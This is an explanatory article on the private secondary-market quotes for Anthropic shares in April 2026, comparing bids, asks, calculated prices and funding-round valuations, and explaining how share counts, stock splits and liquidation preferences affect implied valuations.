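# Secondary-market prices of Anthropic shares in April 2026

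## What is a secondary market for private shares?

Anthropic, the American artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude models, was private until it listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. Its shares had prices before then, but nobody could look them up on an exchange. In February 2026, investors who bought new shares from Anthropic valued the company at $380 billion. In the middle of April, Caplight, a firm that gathers data on trades in private companies, put its value at about $688 billion. Nine days later, the figure on Forge Global, an online marketplace for private shares, was around $1 trillion.

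The two higher figures came from the secondary market, where holders sell existing shares to other investors and the company receives no money. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) use the term for any sale of a private company's securities by one investor to another. Unlike a stock exchange, this market has no single place where all orders are matched, and a holder usually needs the company's consent to sell.

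US law also limits resales. Shares that an investor bought in a private offering, or that an employee received through a staff share plan, are generally restricted securities, which the holder can resell only under an exemption from the rules on public offerings. One common exemption covers ordinary sales by anyone who is not the issuer, an underwriter or a dealer. Rule 144, which falls under this exemption, sets conditions such as a minimum holding period. Another exemption limits who may buy and requires the seller's side to give buyers certain information.

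### New shares, old shares and two classes of stock

In a primary round, the company creates new shares and sells them to investors for cash. Start-ups usually name these rounds by letter, so a Series G follows a Series F. In a secondary sale, a former engineer might sell 1,000 shares to an investment fund. The engineer gets the cash, and the company's cash and total number of shares stay the same. One offering can combine the two. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock-market listing, Anthropic offered new shares alongside shares from existing holders, and told investors that it would receive nothing from the sale of the existing holders' shares.

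A primary round produces two valuations. The pre-money valuation is the value the company and its investors agree on before the new money arrives, and the post-money valuation adds that money. In Anthropic's Series G, investors added $30 billion to a pre-money valuation of $350 billion, so the post-money valuation was $380 billion and the investors received about 7.9% of the company. Both valuations correspond to the same price per share, because the round adds new shares along with the new cash. Comparing one company's pre-money valuation with another's post-money valuation gives a difference that is partly due to using two different measures.

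Investors in primary rounds normally receive preferred stock, while founders and staff mostly hold common stock. If someone buys the company or it winds up, preferred holders get their money back first. Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a page of data on the company's funding, lists the usual terms for the Series G shares: a "non-participating" preference of one times the purchase price, and one-for-one conversion to common stock. An investor who paid $259.14 for a share can therefore either take that amount back or convert and receive the same amount per share as common holders, but not both. If a takeover left $100 for each share, the preferred holder would claim the $259.14 ahead of the common holders, provided there was enough money to pay it. At $400 a share, the preferred holder would convert because the common stock would be worth more than the preference.

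Common stock has no such protection, so a careful buyer should pay somewhat less for it. The discount should shrink as the company's value rises well above what the preferred holders paid. It affects how secondary prices compare with a funding round's headline valuation, because that valuation is based on the price of preferred stock, while the shares employees sell are mostly common.

### How one sale goes through

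Forge's guides for sellers and buyers together describe an ordinary direct sale from start to finish. The prices in the following example are invented.

A former employee with 1,000 shares opens an account, tells the marketplace what she holds and uploads proof of ownership. She then names an ask, the price she wants, such as $300 a share. To choose it, she can use Forge's suggested checklist for sellers, which includes the lowest ask already on the platform, the price in the last funding round, and the price and date of the last completed trade. She can also look at Forge's indicative price, a calculated figure at which nobody is obliged to trade.

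A buyer responds with an offer, or bid, of $270. Forge tells buyers that bids on its marketplace are non-binding. The gap between bid and ask is $30, or 10% of the seller's $300 ask. On a stock exchange, the gap for a heavily traded share can be a cent. For private shares it is often several percent and sometimes 10% or more, because few people know what others have paid. The two sides negotiate and settle on $285. They then sign an agreement, which may take two to five business days.

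The buyer does not own the shares yet. Forge notifies the company, which usually has a right of first refusal, meaning it may buy the shares itself on the terms the holder agreed with the outsider. Sometimes existing shareholders have the same right. A company might use it because it thinks $285 is too low or because it does not want another outside shareholder. The seller then gets her $285 from the company, and the buyer gets no shares. Some shareholders also have co-sale rights. Forge's *Understanding transfer restrictions in the private market* explains that these let them sell a proportional number of their own shares alongside the seller's.

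The company also typically has to approve every trade in its stock, according to *Private Markets, Public Hype*, a guide from Nasdaq Private Market, which runs share sales for private companies. The restrictions are usually in the company's bylaws and its agreements with investors, and a buyer who has not read them may not know they exist.

If the company consents to the sale and declines to buy the shares itself, the parties sign a stock transfer agreement and the buyer pays. The trade closes when the company enters the buyer in its capitalization table, the record of who owns how much of the company. Many companies keep that record on an outside platform such as Carta.

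In most direct trades, Forge charges each side roughly 2% to 4% of the total. With a 3% fee on the $285 price in this example, the buyer pays $293.55 a share and the seller keeps $276.45. Small holdings are harder to sell because most offers start at around $100,000 and a company may refuse to add a shareholder for less.

Forge estimates that a sale usually takes 45 to 60 days from agreement to completion, with most of that time spent on the right of first refusal. Its guides are not quite consistent, because they also give the company 30 to 45 business days to decide. The upper figure is nine weeks, which is longer than the estimate for the whole sale. *The secondary stock sale*, by the investor Gil, gives 30 or 60 days as the normal refusal period. On any of these figures, the buyer and seller agreed on the price of a closed trade weeks before it closed. A direct sale of Anthropic stock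 that closed on 15 April 2026 after 45 to 60 days would have had a price agreed between mid-February and 1 March, shortly after the Series G. Bids and asks are more recent, but nobody has yet traded at those prices. The platforms weigh closed trades against bids and asks differently, which is one reason their figures can differ.

Investors can also buy private shares indirectly through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company or fund set up to hold one investment. The SPV buys the shares, and its investors own units of the SPV rather than the shares themselves. Forge runs such funds, some of which accept as little as $5,000. It says that buyers of the units generally need not worry about the right of first refusal, because Forge has in most cases already settled the matter with the company. That assurance depends on the company having agreed to the arrangement.

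### Who trades, and through whom

Most sellers are employees, former employees and early investors. An employee paid partly in stock options can exercise them, which means buying shares at a price fixed earlier, and then sell some shares to pay for a house or to avoid having all her savings in one company. Early investors may have their own funds to wind up or large gains to collect. Forge lists the price of an Anthropic share in the Series C round of May 2023 as $11.23, and by the Series G a new share cost about 23 times that.

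Companies are taking longer to go public. Forge, citing Morningstar and PitchBook, puts the average age of companies that went public in 2024 at nearly 11 years, up from just under seven in 2014. Employees who joined a start-up early may reasonably want some cash from their shares before it lists.

Buyers on Forge must be accredited investors, a US legal category for those allowed to buy securities that have not gone through the checks of a public offering. It covers institutions, and individuals who have enough income or wealth or hold certain professional credentials. Most people therefore could not have bought Anthropic shares directly in April 2026, even if they had found a willing seller.

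Several kinds of business match buyers with sellers or report on their trades. Marketplaces such as Forge Global and Hiive let holders post asks and buyers post bids. Brokers such as Rainmaker Securities look for a counterparty for a client and help negotiate the deal. Caplight, a data firm, collects trade data from brokers and funds and uses it to estimate prices. A "secondary price" for the same company may therefore come from posted bids and asks, from one broker's clients or from a pool of reported deals.

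### Anthropic's funding rounds and its staff share sale

Anthropic held three primary rounds in the year or so before the April quotes. The table shows the share price Forge lists for the main block of new shares in each round.

| Round | Date | Price per new share | Post-money valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series E | March 2025 | $56.09 | $61.5 billion |
| Series F | September 2025 | $140.97 | $183 billion |
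| Series G | February 2026 | $259.14 | $380 billion |

The valuation grew about 6.2 times in eleven months and the share price about 4.6 times. The number of shares also grew, so the share price better reflects how a holder's own stake has done. Forge also lists smaller blocks at much lower prices, including 13.3 million Series G shares at $20.93, a price that also appears in the Series E and Series F. Because this price stayed the same while the main price more than quadrupled, it was probably fixed in an older contract, such as a loan that converts into stock. It does not show what the company was worth in February.

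Anthropic (2026) announced on 12 February that it had raised $30 billion in its Series G at a post-money valuation of $380 billion. GIC (Singapore's sovereign wealth fund) and the investment firm Coatue led the round. The total included part of the investments that Microsoft and Nvidia had announced earlier. Anthropic put its run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at $14 billion, so the post-money valuation was about 27 times that. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026) gives the pre-money valuation, which the announcement omitted, as $350 billion. The Series F had raised $13 billion, according to GIC (2026), which invested in both rounds.

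While raising this money, Anthropic was also preparing a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff or investors may sell shares at a set price with the company's approval. *Anthropic plans employee tender offer at US$350 bil valuation* (Mascarenhas and Ghaffary, 2026) reported on 4 February, citing a person familiar with the plan, that the offer would value the company at at least $350 billion, the pre-money figure then under discussion for the funding round. Later that month, Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* gave the terms, relaying another Bloomberg report. Outside investors, not Anthropic, would buy the shares and had $5 billion to $6 billion to spend. Current and former staff with at least a year's service could sell.

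Staff probably did not sell at a discount, although $350 billion is 8% less than $380 billion. If the tender used the same pre-money basis as the round, they would have received about $259 a share, the same price the Series G investors paid. Those terms would have slightly favored staff, who were presumably selling common stock at the price of preferred. The $6 billion sale was also small, at about 1.7% of the $350 billion valuation.

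Anthropic's tender closed around the start of April, and many employees chose not to sell, according to Smalera (2026) in *Anthropic's tender priced at $350B. The market said $1T*. Smalera argues that a tender price is not a market price, because the company decides who may bid and who may sell, the buyers are often existing shareholders, and an employee who thinks the price is too low cannot turn to another bidder within the tender. He has an interest in this conclusion, since he edits the publications of Augment, a firm that makes its money from private-share trading outside such tenders. He also concedes that real cash changes hands and that the buyers have no reason to overpay. His claim that everyone who sets a tender price gains from a high one fits Anthropic badly, since he complains that this price was too low. His main point still holds. A tender shows what a chosen group of buyers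 would pay on terms the company accepted, and when many holders decline, it shows that those holders wanted more.

An employee who declined could keep the shares or look for another buyer. Selling to another buyer required Anthropic's consent. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns Investors to Avoid Certain Secondary Markets* (2026) reports that in May the company publicly named eight firms that it said were offering its shares in breach of its transfer restrictions.

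## What prices were quoted for Anthropic in April 2026?

Quotes for Anthropic rose from about $600 billion at the start of April 2026 to around $1 trillion on 23 April. They were a mix of bids, asks, prices calculated by data firms, and a remark by one chief executive. Apart from the staff tender at $350 billion, no published secondary figure was the price of an identified, completed sale.

### From $557 billion to $688 billion

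Secondary prices were already well above the February Series G price when April began. Morningstar's *Unicorn Market Monitor* (2026) gives a calculated value of $556.6 billion for 31 March, 46% more than the $380 billion Series G valuation. Morningstar, an investment research firm, used data from Caplight and other sources. Smalera's *Power 20 Q1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share price on Augment's trading platform rose 59.4% between January and March. Trading interest there nearly tripled over the quarter, and Anthropic replaced the rocket company SpaceX as the most active company.

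On 1 April, Parmar (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Falling Out of Favor With Secondary Buyers* that two marketplaces, Augment and Next Round Capital, were receiving bids that valued Anthropic at roughly $600 billion. Next Round's founder, Ken Smythe, said that buyers had $2 billion in cash ready for Anthropic shares, and Hiive had registered more than $1.6 billion of demand. These amounts are stated demand, and sales may have been far smaller. Parmar also reported that direct sales needed Anthropic's permission, so investors were selling their interests through special purpose vehicles (SPVs) instead. Some of the bids at the $600 billion valuation may therefore have been for units in an SPV rather than shares.

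On 14 April, Business Insider published Caplight's estimate that Anthropic was worth $688 billion. The American Bazaar, which relayed the story, adds that this was 75% more than three months earlier. That implies an estimate of about $393 billion in mid-January, which was above the Series G valuation about a month before that round closed.

The $688 billion is an estimate by Caplight, a data firm, and not a trading price, although The American Bazaar describes Caplight as an exchange. It is 24% higher than Morningstar's value for 31 March, but the two firms calculate their figures differently, so the price may have risen by more or less than that over those two weeks.

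### The trillion-dollar quotes of 23 April

Nine days later, Business Insider reported new figures, which several other outlets repeated. The best known came from Kelly Rodriques, chief executive of Forge Global. The Next Web's *Anthropic reportedly hits $1 trillion implied valuation on secondary markets* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's valuation was "hovering around the $1 trillion mark". He did not say whether he meant closed trades, bids, asks or some average of them.

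Glen Anderson, who runs the broker Rainmaker Securities, said he had just been able to buy shares at a valuation of $960 billion, which he would have thought impossible a month before. Reports differ on whether this was a bid or an ask. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic surpasses biggest rival OpenAI in secondary market valuation* presents the $960 billion as an offer from a venture capital firm, which would make it a bid. The Next Web and Fahrutdinov, in *'Total wild card'*, both say someone offered the shares to Anderson, which makes it an ask. Their version fits better with his other comment that competing buyers would take such shares within hours.

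Ken Sawyer of Saints Capital, a firm that buys stakes from existing holders, knew of a shareholder willing to sell at a much higher valuation, $1.15 trillion. Jesse Leimgruber, a start-up founder who owned Anthropic shares, wrote on X that a prominent growth fund, which he did not name, had offered to buy at $1.05 trillion. Tom's Hardware also mentions an investor on LinkedIn who offered a 14-acre estate in exchange for shares at a valuation of more than $800 billion.

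The fund bid $1.05 trillion, 9% more than the $960 billion Anderson's seller was asking. On a stock exchange, those two orders would have matched immediately. Perhaps the fund did not know about Anderson's seller, or wanted more shares than that seller had. The bid and the ask may also have been for different things, such as shares and SPV units with fees attached. Asks alone ranged from $960 billion to $1.15 trillion, a spread of 20%, so there was no single market price that day.

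Most of the sources for these prices also stood to gain from high ones. Forge and Rainmaker earn fees on trades, and Leimgruber held shares. Sawyer is an exception, since his firm makes its money by buying stakes and would benefit from low prices. Coverage in multiple outlets adds little evidence, because they largely repeated one article.

Particle.news' *Anthropic Tops $1 Trillion in Secondary-Market Valuation, Overtaking OpenAI*, a summary of other outlets' coverage, gives Hiive's share price that same week as about $900, up 211% in three months. Hiive also calculates its price, using a weighted average of matches between buyers and sellers, bids, and sellers' listings. Matches count most, but Hiive warns that some never become completed transactions. The 211% rise implies a price of about $289 in late January, which, like Caplight's, was only modestly above the $259.14 that Series G investors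 paid in February. By late April, Hiive's price was about three and a half times the Series G price. That is a larger multiple than the $1 trillion valuation is of the Series G valuation, although converting a share price into a company valuation depends on the share count.

Crypto tokens linked to Anthropic have implied a valuation of about $1.2 trillion, according to *Anthropic's on-chain pre-IPO market value jumps to $1.2 trillion, overtakes OpenAI* (Batycka).

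### Forge's other figure

Forge also shows buyers and sellers an indicative price, which it calls the Forge Price. Forge's *How to invest in Anthropic pre-IPO* puts it at $264.57 a share on 30 April, valuing Anthropic at $387.97 billion. That is 2% above the Series G and 61% below the figure that Forge's chief executive had given a week earlier.

Forge calculates the Forge Price with a model that uses funding-round prices, secondary trades and indications of interest, and it cautions that the price may be based on very few trades or indications. At the end of April, Anthropic's Forge Price implied that the company's value had hardly changed since February, while another Forge number, reported in the news, implied that it had more than doubled. "The price on Forge" could therefore mean either number.

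### OpenAI in the same weeks

Much of the coverage on 23 April was about Anthropic overtaking OpenAI. OpenAI had announced on 31 March that it had completed a $122 billion primary round at a valuation of $852 billion, but its existing shares were selling poorly. Morningstar calculated a secondary value of $761.5 billion for that day, about 10% below the round, and Parmar reports bids at about $765 billion on Next Round. Around half a dozen institutions had asked Next Round to sell about $600 million of OpenAI shares, and Smythe could not find a buyer among the hundreds of investors he deals with.

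Forge's OpenAI figure on 23 April was much higher, at about $880 billion, or 3% above the round. That is hard to reconcile with other evidence in the same coverage. Caplight had counted five sellers of OpenAI shares for every buyer in the first quarter, and Anderson described interest as "tepid", with bids often below the last round. Prices also moved in opposite directions on different platforms. OpenAI's shares fell 22% on Augment in the first quarter, to $687.68, but rose 8.5% on Hiive over the three months to late April, to $608.

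At the end of March, OpenAI was worth 37% more than Anthropic on Morningstar's figures, but on the Forge figures of 23 April, Anthropic was worth 14% more than OpenAI. Other evidence also suggests the gap was narrowing quickly, since bids for Anthropic were rising while OpenAI's sellers struggled. Whether Anthropic had moved ahead depends on the figures used. Caplight's $688 billion was still below every OpenAI valuation reported that month, and the Forge Price for Anthropic was less than half of the $880 billion.

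### Offers to buy new shares from Anthropic

Business Insider and Bloomberg both reported on 14 April that Anthropic had also received several offers of new investment. Reuters (2026), summarizing Business Insider, describes valuations "as high as" $800 billion, whereas Bloomberg reported about $800 billion "or higher". Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not verify either.

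Anthropic had so far resisted the offers. A longer version of the Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore adds that the discussions were at an early stage and that the details could change or a deal could fall through. Augment's *Anthropic says no to 800 billion* suggests that the company did not need the money. It also argues that selling shares at an $800 billion valuation and listing at a higher price a few months later would be awkward for both old and new investors. Axios' *Pro Rata* reported that Anthropic raised $65 billion at the end of May, which makes the first explanation look weak in hindsight. Anthropic may have resisted the April offers because it expected a better price.

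By the end of April, Anthropic was more receptive to funding offers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Weighs Funding Offers at Over $900 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported on 29 April that the company had begun to consider a round at a valuation of more than $900 billion. These talks were also at a very early stage, and Anthropic had not accepted any offer.

Amazon and Google agreed in April to buy new shares at a far lower valuation. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported on 21 April that Amazon would invest $5 billion at a valuation of $350 billion before the new money, with up to $20 billion more to follow. Three days later, Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that Google had committed $10 billion in cash, also at $350 billion, and would add another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets.

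Google's $10 billion buys about 2.8% of Anthropic at a valuation of $350 billion before the new money, but would buy only about 1% at $1 trillion. If the quotes of 23 April were right, Google was getting shares worth around $28 billion for $10 billion.

Bloomberg inferred that Amazon had negotiated better terms than other recent investors. Amazon's terms were clearly better than those of investors then offering to invest at an $800 billion valuation. Whether they were also better than the Series G investors' terms depends on what Amazon's $350 billion valuation covered. The Series G round in February had the same pre-money valuation, so Amazon may have paid the same price per share. If the $350 billion included the shares issued in that round, Amazon paid about 8% less.

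These deals are poor evidence of what an ordinary investor would have paid, because Anthropic may have accepted a low share price in return for other benefits. Google was also going to support a large expansion of Anthropic's computing capacity, and Amazon's investment strengthened an existing partnership. Still, Google and Amazon had committed billions of dollars, which nobody behind the $1 trillion quotes is known to have done.

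### The April figures side by side

The table gives each figure as a multiple of the $380 billion Series G valuation. Hiive quotes a price per share, so its figure is given as a multiple of the Series G share price.

| Date | Figure | What it was | Multiple of Series G | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | $556.6 billion | Calculated price | 1.46 | Morningstar |
| 1 April | About $600 billion | Bids on Augment and Next Round | 1.58 | Parmar |
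| 14 April | $688 billion | Calculated price, Caplight | 1.81 | The American Bazaar |
| 14–15 April | About $800 billion or more | Offers for new shares, resisted | 2.11 | Bloomberg |
| 21 April | $350 billion | Agreed purchase of new shares, Amazon | 0.92 | Bloomberg |
| 23 April | $960 billion | Ask, through Rainmaker | 2.53 | The Next Web |
| 23 April | Around $1 trillion | Remark by Forge's chief executive, basis not stated | 2.63 | The Next Web |
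| 23 April | $1.05 trillion | Bid from an unnamed growth fund | 2.76 | The Next Web |
| 23 April | $1.15 trillion | Ask from an unnamed holder | 3.03 | The Next Web |
| Late April | About $900 a share | Calculated price, Hiive | 3.47 | Particle.news |
| 24 April | $350 billion | Agreed purchase of new shares, Google | 0.92 | Bloomberg |
| 29 April | Over $900 billion | Offers for new shares, under consideration | 2.37 | Bloomberg |
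| 30 April | $387.97 billion | Calculated price, Forge Price | 1.02 | Forge |

### Why offers for new shares and quotes for old ones differ

In mid-April, Caplight's $688 billion valuation was 86% of the $800 billion valuation that investors were offering for new shares. By the end of the month, the roughly $1 trillion that Forge's chief executive cited was above the roughly $900 billion then under discussion for new shares. Secondary-market and funding-round valuations can differ for several reasons, some of which raise the secondary figure relative to the other and some of which lower it.

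New shares are normally preferred stock, whose holders are paid first in a takeover, while employees mostly sell common stock. The Next Web reports that buyers of existing shares get no board rights and cannot force a sale or a listing. These differences should make new shares worth more than existing ones, which fits the figures from mid-April but not those from the end of the month.

The size of the purchase could explain the later pattern. One eager buyer is enough for a small block of shares, but a company raising tens of billions of dollars has to find a price that many large investors will accept. *Q2 2026 US VC Secondary Market Watch* (Zheng and Wilkins, 2026) gives the value of trades in all private companies over the year to June 2026 as $3.5 billion on Hiive, $1.2 billion through Rainmaker and $442 million on Augment. Caplight recorded $4.7 billion. Even with overlapping trades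 counted more than once, these totals add up to about $9.8 billion, less than Google's single payment to Anthropic. A price at which a few million dollars' worth of shares sells in this market might not hold for a $30 billion sale.

A large investor may also pay extra to buy a stake of several billion dollars from the company at once if it cannot collect one from scattered sellers. Size can therefore push the price of new shares up or down, depending on how much the investor wants a large stake and how much the company wants to raise.

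Investors in a primary round can usually examine the company's accounts before investing, but many secondary buyers cannot. Zheng and Wilkins note that secondary purchases often come without information rights, which entitle the holder to regular financial reports from the company. In April, a buyer without these rights might have known that Anthropic's run-rate revenue had passed $30 billion but not what its costs were or how long its customers' contracts lasted. A cautious buyer would pay less because of this, but one afraid of missing out might pay more than someone who had seen the accounts.

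The investors who offered $800 billion had not signed anything, and bids on a marketplace such as Forge are non-binding. Either figure could have fallen in serious negotiations, or risen if a rival bidder had appeared.

Part of the gap in mid-April may also have come from how valuations were stated. A quote for existing shares should be compared with an offer's pre-money valuation, which excludes the money being raised. Bloomberg compared the $800 billion with February's pre-money valuation of $350 billion, while Reuters compared it with the post-money valuation of $380 billion. Neither reported whether the investors meant $800 billion as a pre-money or post-money figure. If it was pre-money, Caplight's estimate was 86% of it. If it was post-money and the round would have raised $65 billion, as the one in May did, the comparable figure was $735 billion and Caplight's estimate was 94% of that.

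It is also unclear whether the "over $900 billion" of 29 April was a pre-money or post-money valuation. Forge lists the May round, the Series H, at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. Subtracting the $65 billion of new money gives a pre-money valuation of $900 billion. The final terms were therefore close to the April figure if that figure was pre-money, and about 7% above $900 billion if it was post-money.

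## How does the price of one share become a valuation of the whole company?

An implied valuation is the price of one share multiplied by a count of all the company's shares. The count matters as much as the price, but private companies seldom publish it. The formula also assumes that every share is worth as much as the one that sold.

In April 2026, outsiders could work out a share count for Anthropic from its last funding round. The Series G post-money valuation of $380 billion, divided by the $259.14 share price, gives about 1.466 billion shares. Forge evidently used the same count, because dividing its indicative valuation for 30 April by its indicative price gives the same number.

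The table uses this count to convert the main April figures from valuations to share prices, or the other way round.

| April figure | As quoted | Equivalent on 1.466 billion shares |
|---|---|---|
| Caplight's estimate | $688 billion | $469 a share |
| Offers for new shares, mid-April | $800 billion | $546 a share |
| Ask through Rainmaker | $960 billion | $655 a share |
| Remark by Forge's chief executive | $1 trillion | $682 a share |
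| Highest reported ask | $1.15 trillion | $784 a share |
| Hiive's price | $900 a share | $1.32 trillion |

Hiive's price therefore implied a valuation 32% above the $1 trillion in the headlines. A different share count cannot plausibly explain the gap. Anthropic would be worth $1 trillion at $900 a share only if it had 1.11 billion shares. That is roughly the number implied by its Series E in March 2025, and Anthropic had issued many more shares since then.

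The Series G share count was slightly out of date by late April, because new investment and staff awards keep adding shares. The Series H in May, at $589.01 a share and a $965 billion valuation, implies 1.638 billion shares, 12% more than in February. With that many shares, Hiive's price of $900 would value the company at $1.47 trillion, and a $1 trillion valuation would mean $610 a share instead of $682.

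Dividing a funding round's valuation by its share price gives the share count behind that valuation, and the figures Anthropic published in October came close to the result. Allocations, which sells services for setting up private investment funds, overstated the uncertainty in July when it warned that anyone quoting a total share count was guessing, because Anthropic had not yet published its prospectus.

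### $1.02 trillion or $1.4 trillion at the same price

EconoTimes' *Anthropic's June Share Price Supports an Implied Value Near $998 Billion* (2026) bases its $998 billion valuation on about 16.94 billion shares, ten times as many as the Series H implied. That works out at about $58.90 a share, a tenth of the Series H price. Anthropic had evidently split each old share into ten new ones. A split doesn't change the company's value or anyone's stake in it, but it means that a price of $682 in April corresponds to $68.20 at the time of the listing.

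On 10 November, Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 for the shares it planned to list, though it eventually sold them at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). News outlets disagreed about the company's valuation at the top of that range. *Anthropic targets valuation around $1T in blockbuster AI IPO, below initial expectation* (Sorace, 2026) gave $1.02 trillion, while *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) gave $1.4 trillion, which is 37% higher.

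Both valuations are correct. The lower one is based on outstanding shares, the shares that holders would own after the listing. The higher one is based on the fully diluted share count, which adds the shares that options, stock awards and convertible securities would create. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) takes most of the numbers from the filing.

| Shares | Number | Value at $78 |
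|---|---|---|
| Outstanding after the listing | 13.09 billion | $1.02 trillion |
| Staff options | 1.77 billion | $138 billion |
| Restricted stock units | 1.07 billion | $84 billion |
| Other securities that could become shares | About 2 billion | About $157 billion |
| Fully diluted | About 18 billion | About $1.4 trillion |

Restricted stock units are promises to give staff shares once they have worked long enough. The "other securities" line is what remains after subtracting the first three from $1.4 trillion. Bot Mutiny counted options and stock units but left out the other securities, which gave a third valuation, $1.24 trillion. It was unsure whether the 13.09 billion included the shares that Google, Nvidia and other partners had agreed to buy privately for $26 billion. Singh writes in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* that it included them.

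Another way to check the fully diluted figure is to add up the shares. Before the listing there were about 16.94 billion, fully diluted. Anthropic planned to sell 801 million more to the public, and $26 billion buys another 333 million at $78 each. The total is 18.1 billion shares, worth $1.41 trillion at that price.

Some shares don't belong in a valuation because they have no claim on the company's profits or assets. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share that has no economic rights, though it gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters and may be very valuable to them.

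Which count is better depends on the purpose. Stock-market tables usually multiply the price by outstanding shares. Someone who wants to know what fraction of Anthropic a share represents should include the options, because staff are almost certain to exercise them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) gives the options' average exercise price as $2.91, so staff would pay about $5.2 billion for shares worth $138 billion. Analysts often adjust for options by assuming the company spends this money on buying back stock, but at $78 a share that would retire only 66 million shares. The stock units are less certain to become shares, since none of those in the filing had met their service condition by 19 November and some staff will leave before meeting it.

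Private funding rounds normally use the fully diluted count, and Anthropic's figures fit that practice. Subtracting the newly sold shares from the 13.09 billion leaves about 11.9 billion outstanding before the listing. At the Series H price, adjusted for the split, those shares were worth about $700 billion, not $965 billion. Two platforms could therefore have agreed on Anthropic's share price in April and still published valuations more than a quarter apart, if one used outstanding shares and the other used the fully diluted count.

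### Why some Series G shares cost $20.93

Forge Global's *Anthropic IPO* lists Series G shares at three prices: 13.3 million at $20.93, 2.1 million at $233.22, and 112.8 million at the full price of $259.14. It does not explain the two lower prices, but the shares at those prices look like conversions of earlier notes.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares, usually in a later funding round. To reward the lender for investing early, the contract often gives a discount on the new round's price or sets a maximum price for the exchange. The $233.22 price is 90% of $259.14, which would fit a 10% discount. Anthropic's Series D ($27 and $30) and Series E ($50.48 and $56.09) share prices have the same pattern.

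The $20.93 looks more like a maximum price, because it stayed the same from the Series E through the Series H. Holders had paid about $4.25 billion for the 203 million shares they received at that price across those four rounds.

Amazon probably received many of the cheap shares. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Amazon's accounts record $8 billion of convertible notes, bought between 2023 and 2025, that are now converting to nonvoting preferred stock. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the conversion terms were undisclosed, so particular notes are hard to match with particular blocks of shares.

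Anthropic's accounts also support this. The company reported a loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026. *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) explains that $72 billion of that was a non-cash charge for the right to convert its notes into shares. The charge grew with the value of Anthropic's shares. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the notes had in effect already converted.

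The size of the charge is plausible. Forge Global lists 163 million Series H shares at either $20.93 or $50.48. Their holders paid $5.5 billion for shares worth $96 billion at the round's full price. The case for note conversions is strong overall, but the evidence for any single block, including the Series G shares at $20.93, is indirect.

The right price for valuing the company is the $259.14 per share that new investors paid. The average price in the Series G was lower because it includes the cheap shares. Dividing the $30 billion raised by all 128.2 million shares in the round gives an average of $234, and multiplying that by 1.466 billion gives a valuation of $343 billion, which is too low. The cheap shares also gave the round's investors 8.7% of the company, rather than the 7.9% that the headline figures imply.

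### When the newest shares are worth more than the rest

A share bought at a discount through a note can be worth as much as one bought at full price, but shares with different rights may differ in value, and the formula ignores this. Suppose a start-up has 90 common shares and sells 10 new preferred shares at $10 each. The formula values the 100 shares at $1,000 in total. Now suppose the company is equally likely to sell for $1,500 or $50. At $1,500, the preferred holders convert to common shares and every share receives $15. At $50, the preferred holders are paid first and receive the full amount, or $5 a share, while the common holders get nothing.

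On average, a preferred share is worth $10, so its buyers paid a fair price. A common share is worth $7.50, and the whole company is worth $775. The formula gives $1,000, which is 29% too high.

Gornall and Strebulaev (2019), in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, measured this effect in 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took the terms of each share class from legal filings and used a model to value each class separately. They found that reported valuations were on average 48% above fair value, and more than twice fair value at 14 companies. Almost half of the companies, 65 in all, had fair values below $1 billion.

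The overstatement was large because many recent investors had negotiated more than an ordinary preference. At 14% of the companies, they were guaranteed a return in a stock-market listing, typically through extra shares if the listing price was too low. At 24% they could veto a listing below a certain price, and at 32% they ranked ahead of all other investors. Common shares had none of these protections, and Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that the formula overvalued them by 58%.

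The paper has had some influence outside universities. Cornerstone Research's *Challenges in the Valuation of VC Backed Companies* (2022) cites the 48% figure and predicts more legal disputes over such valuations. Cornerstone provides expert witnesses for lawsuits, so it has a commercial interest in that prediction.

The 48% calls for caution because nobody can observe a private company's fair value. The figure therefore depends on the model, especially on the probability it assigns to a bad outcome. If the start-up in the example had only a 10% chance of the $50 sale, a preferred share would be worth $14 and a common share $13.50. The formula would then overstate the company's value by just 3%. Preferences also usually disappear when a company lists, because preferred stock converts to common. The 48% is an average over companies with very different contracts, so it cannot simply be subtracted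 from any one company's valuation.

### How far this applies to Anthropic

According to Forge Global's page, every series of Anthropic's preferred stock, including Series G, has a liquidation preference of one times the purchase price and converts one-for-one into common stock, and all the series rank equally. Series G investors therefore do not rank ahead of earlier investors, unlike the newest investors at about a third of the companies in Gornall and Strebulaev's sample. Forge's data do not cover guaranteed returns or vetoes over a public listing, so Anthropic may have granted such protections.

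The preferences were also small compared with the company's value. By April, investors had paid about $53 billion for all of Anthropic's preferred stock, which was 14% of the Series G valuation and 5% of $1 trillion.

These terms would have cost common holders fairly little even in a very bad outcome. Suppose a buyer had taken over Anthropic for $190 billion, half its February valuation, and the company had no debts to repay first. An equal split among 1.466 billion shares would give each one about $130. Series F and Series G investors who had paid more than that would instead take back their purchase price, about $42 billion in total. The other preferred holders would convert to common stock, and each remaining share would receive about $117. The preferences would reduce the common holders' payout by 10%, far less than they would already have lost from the fall in the company's value. In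 a sale above $380 billion, the preferences would cost them nothing.

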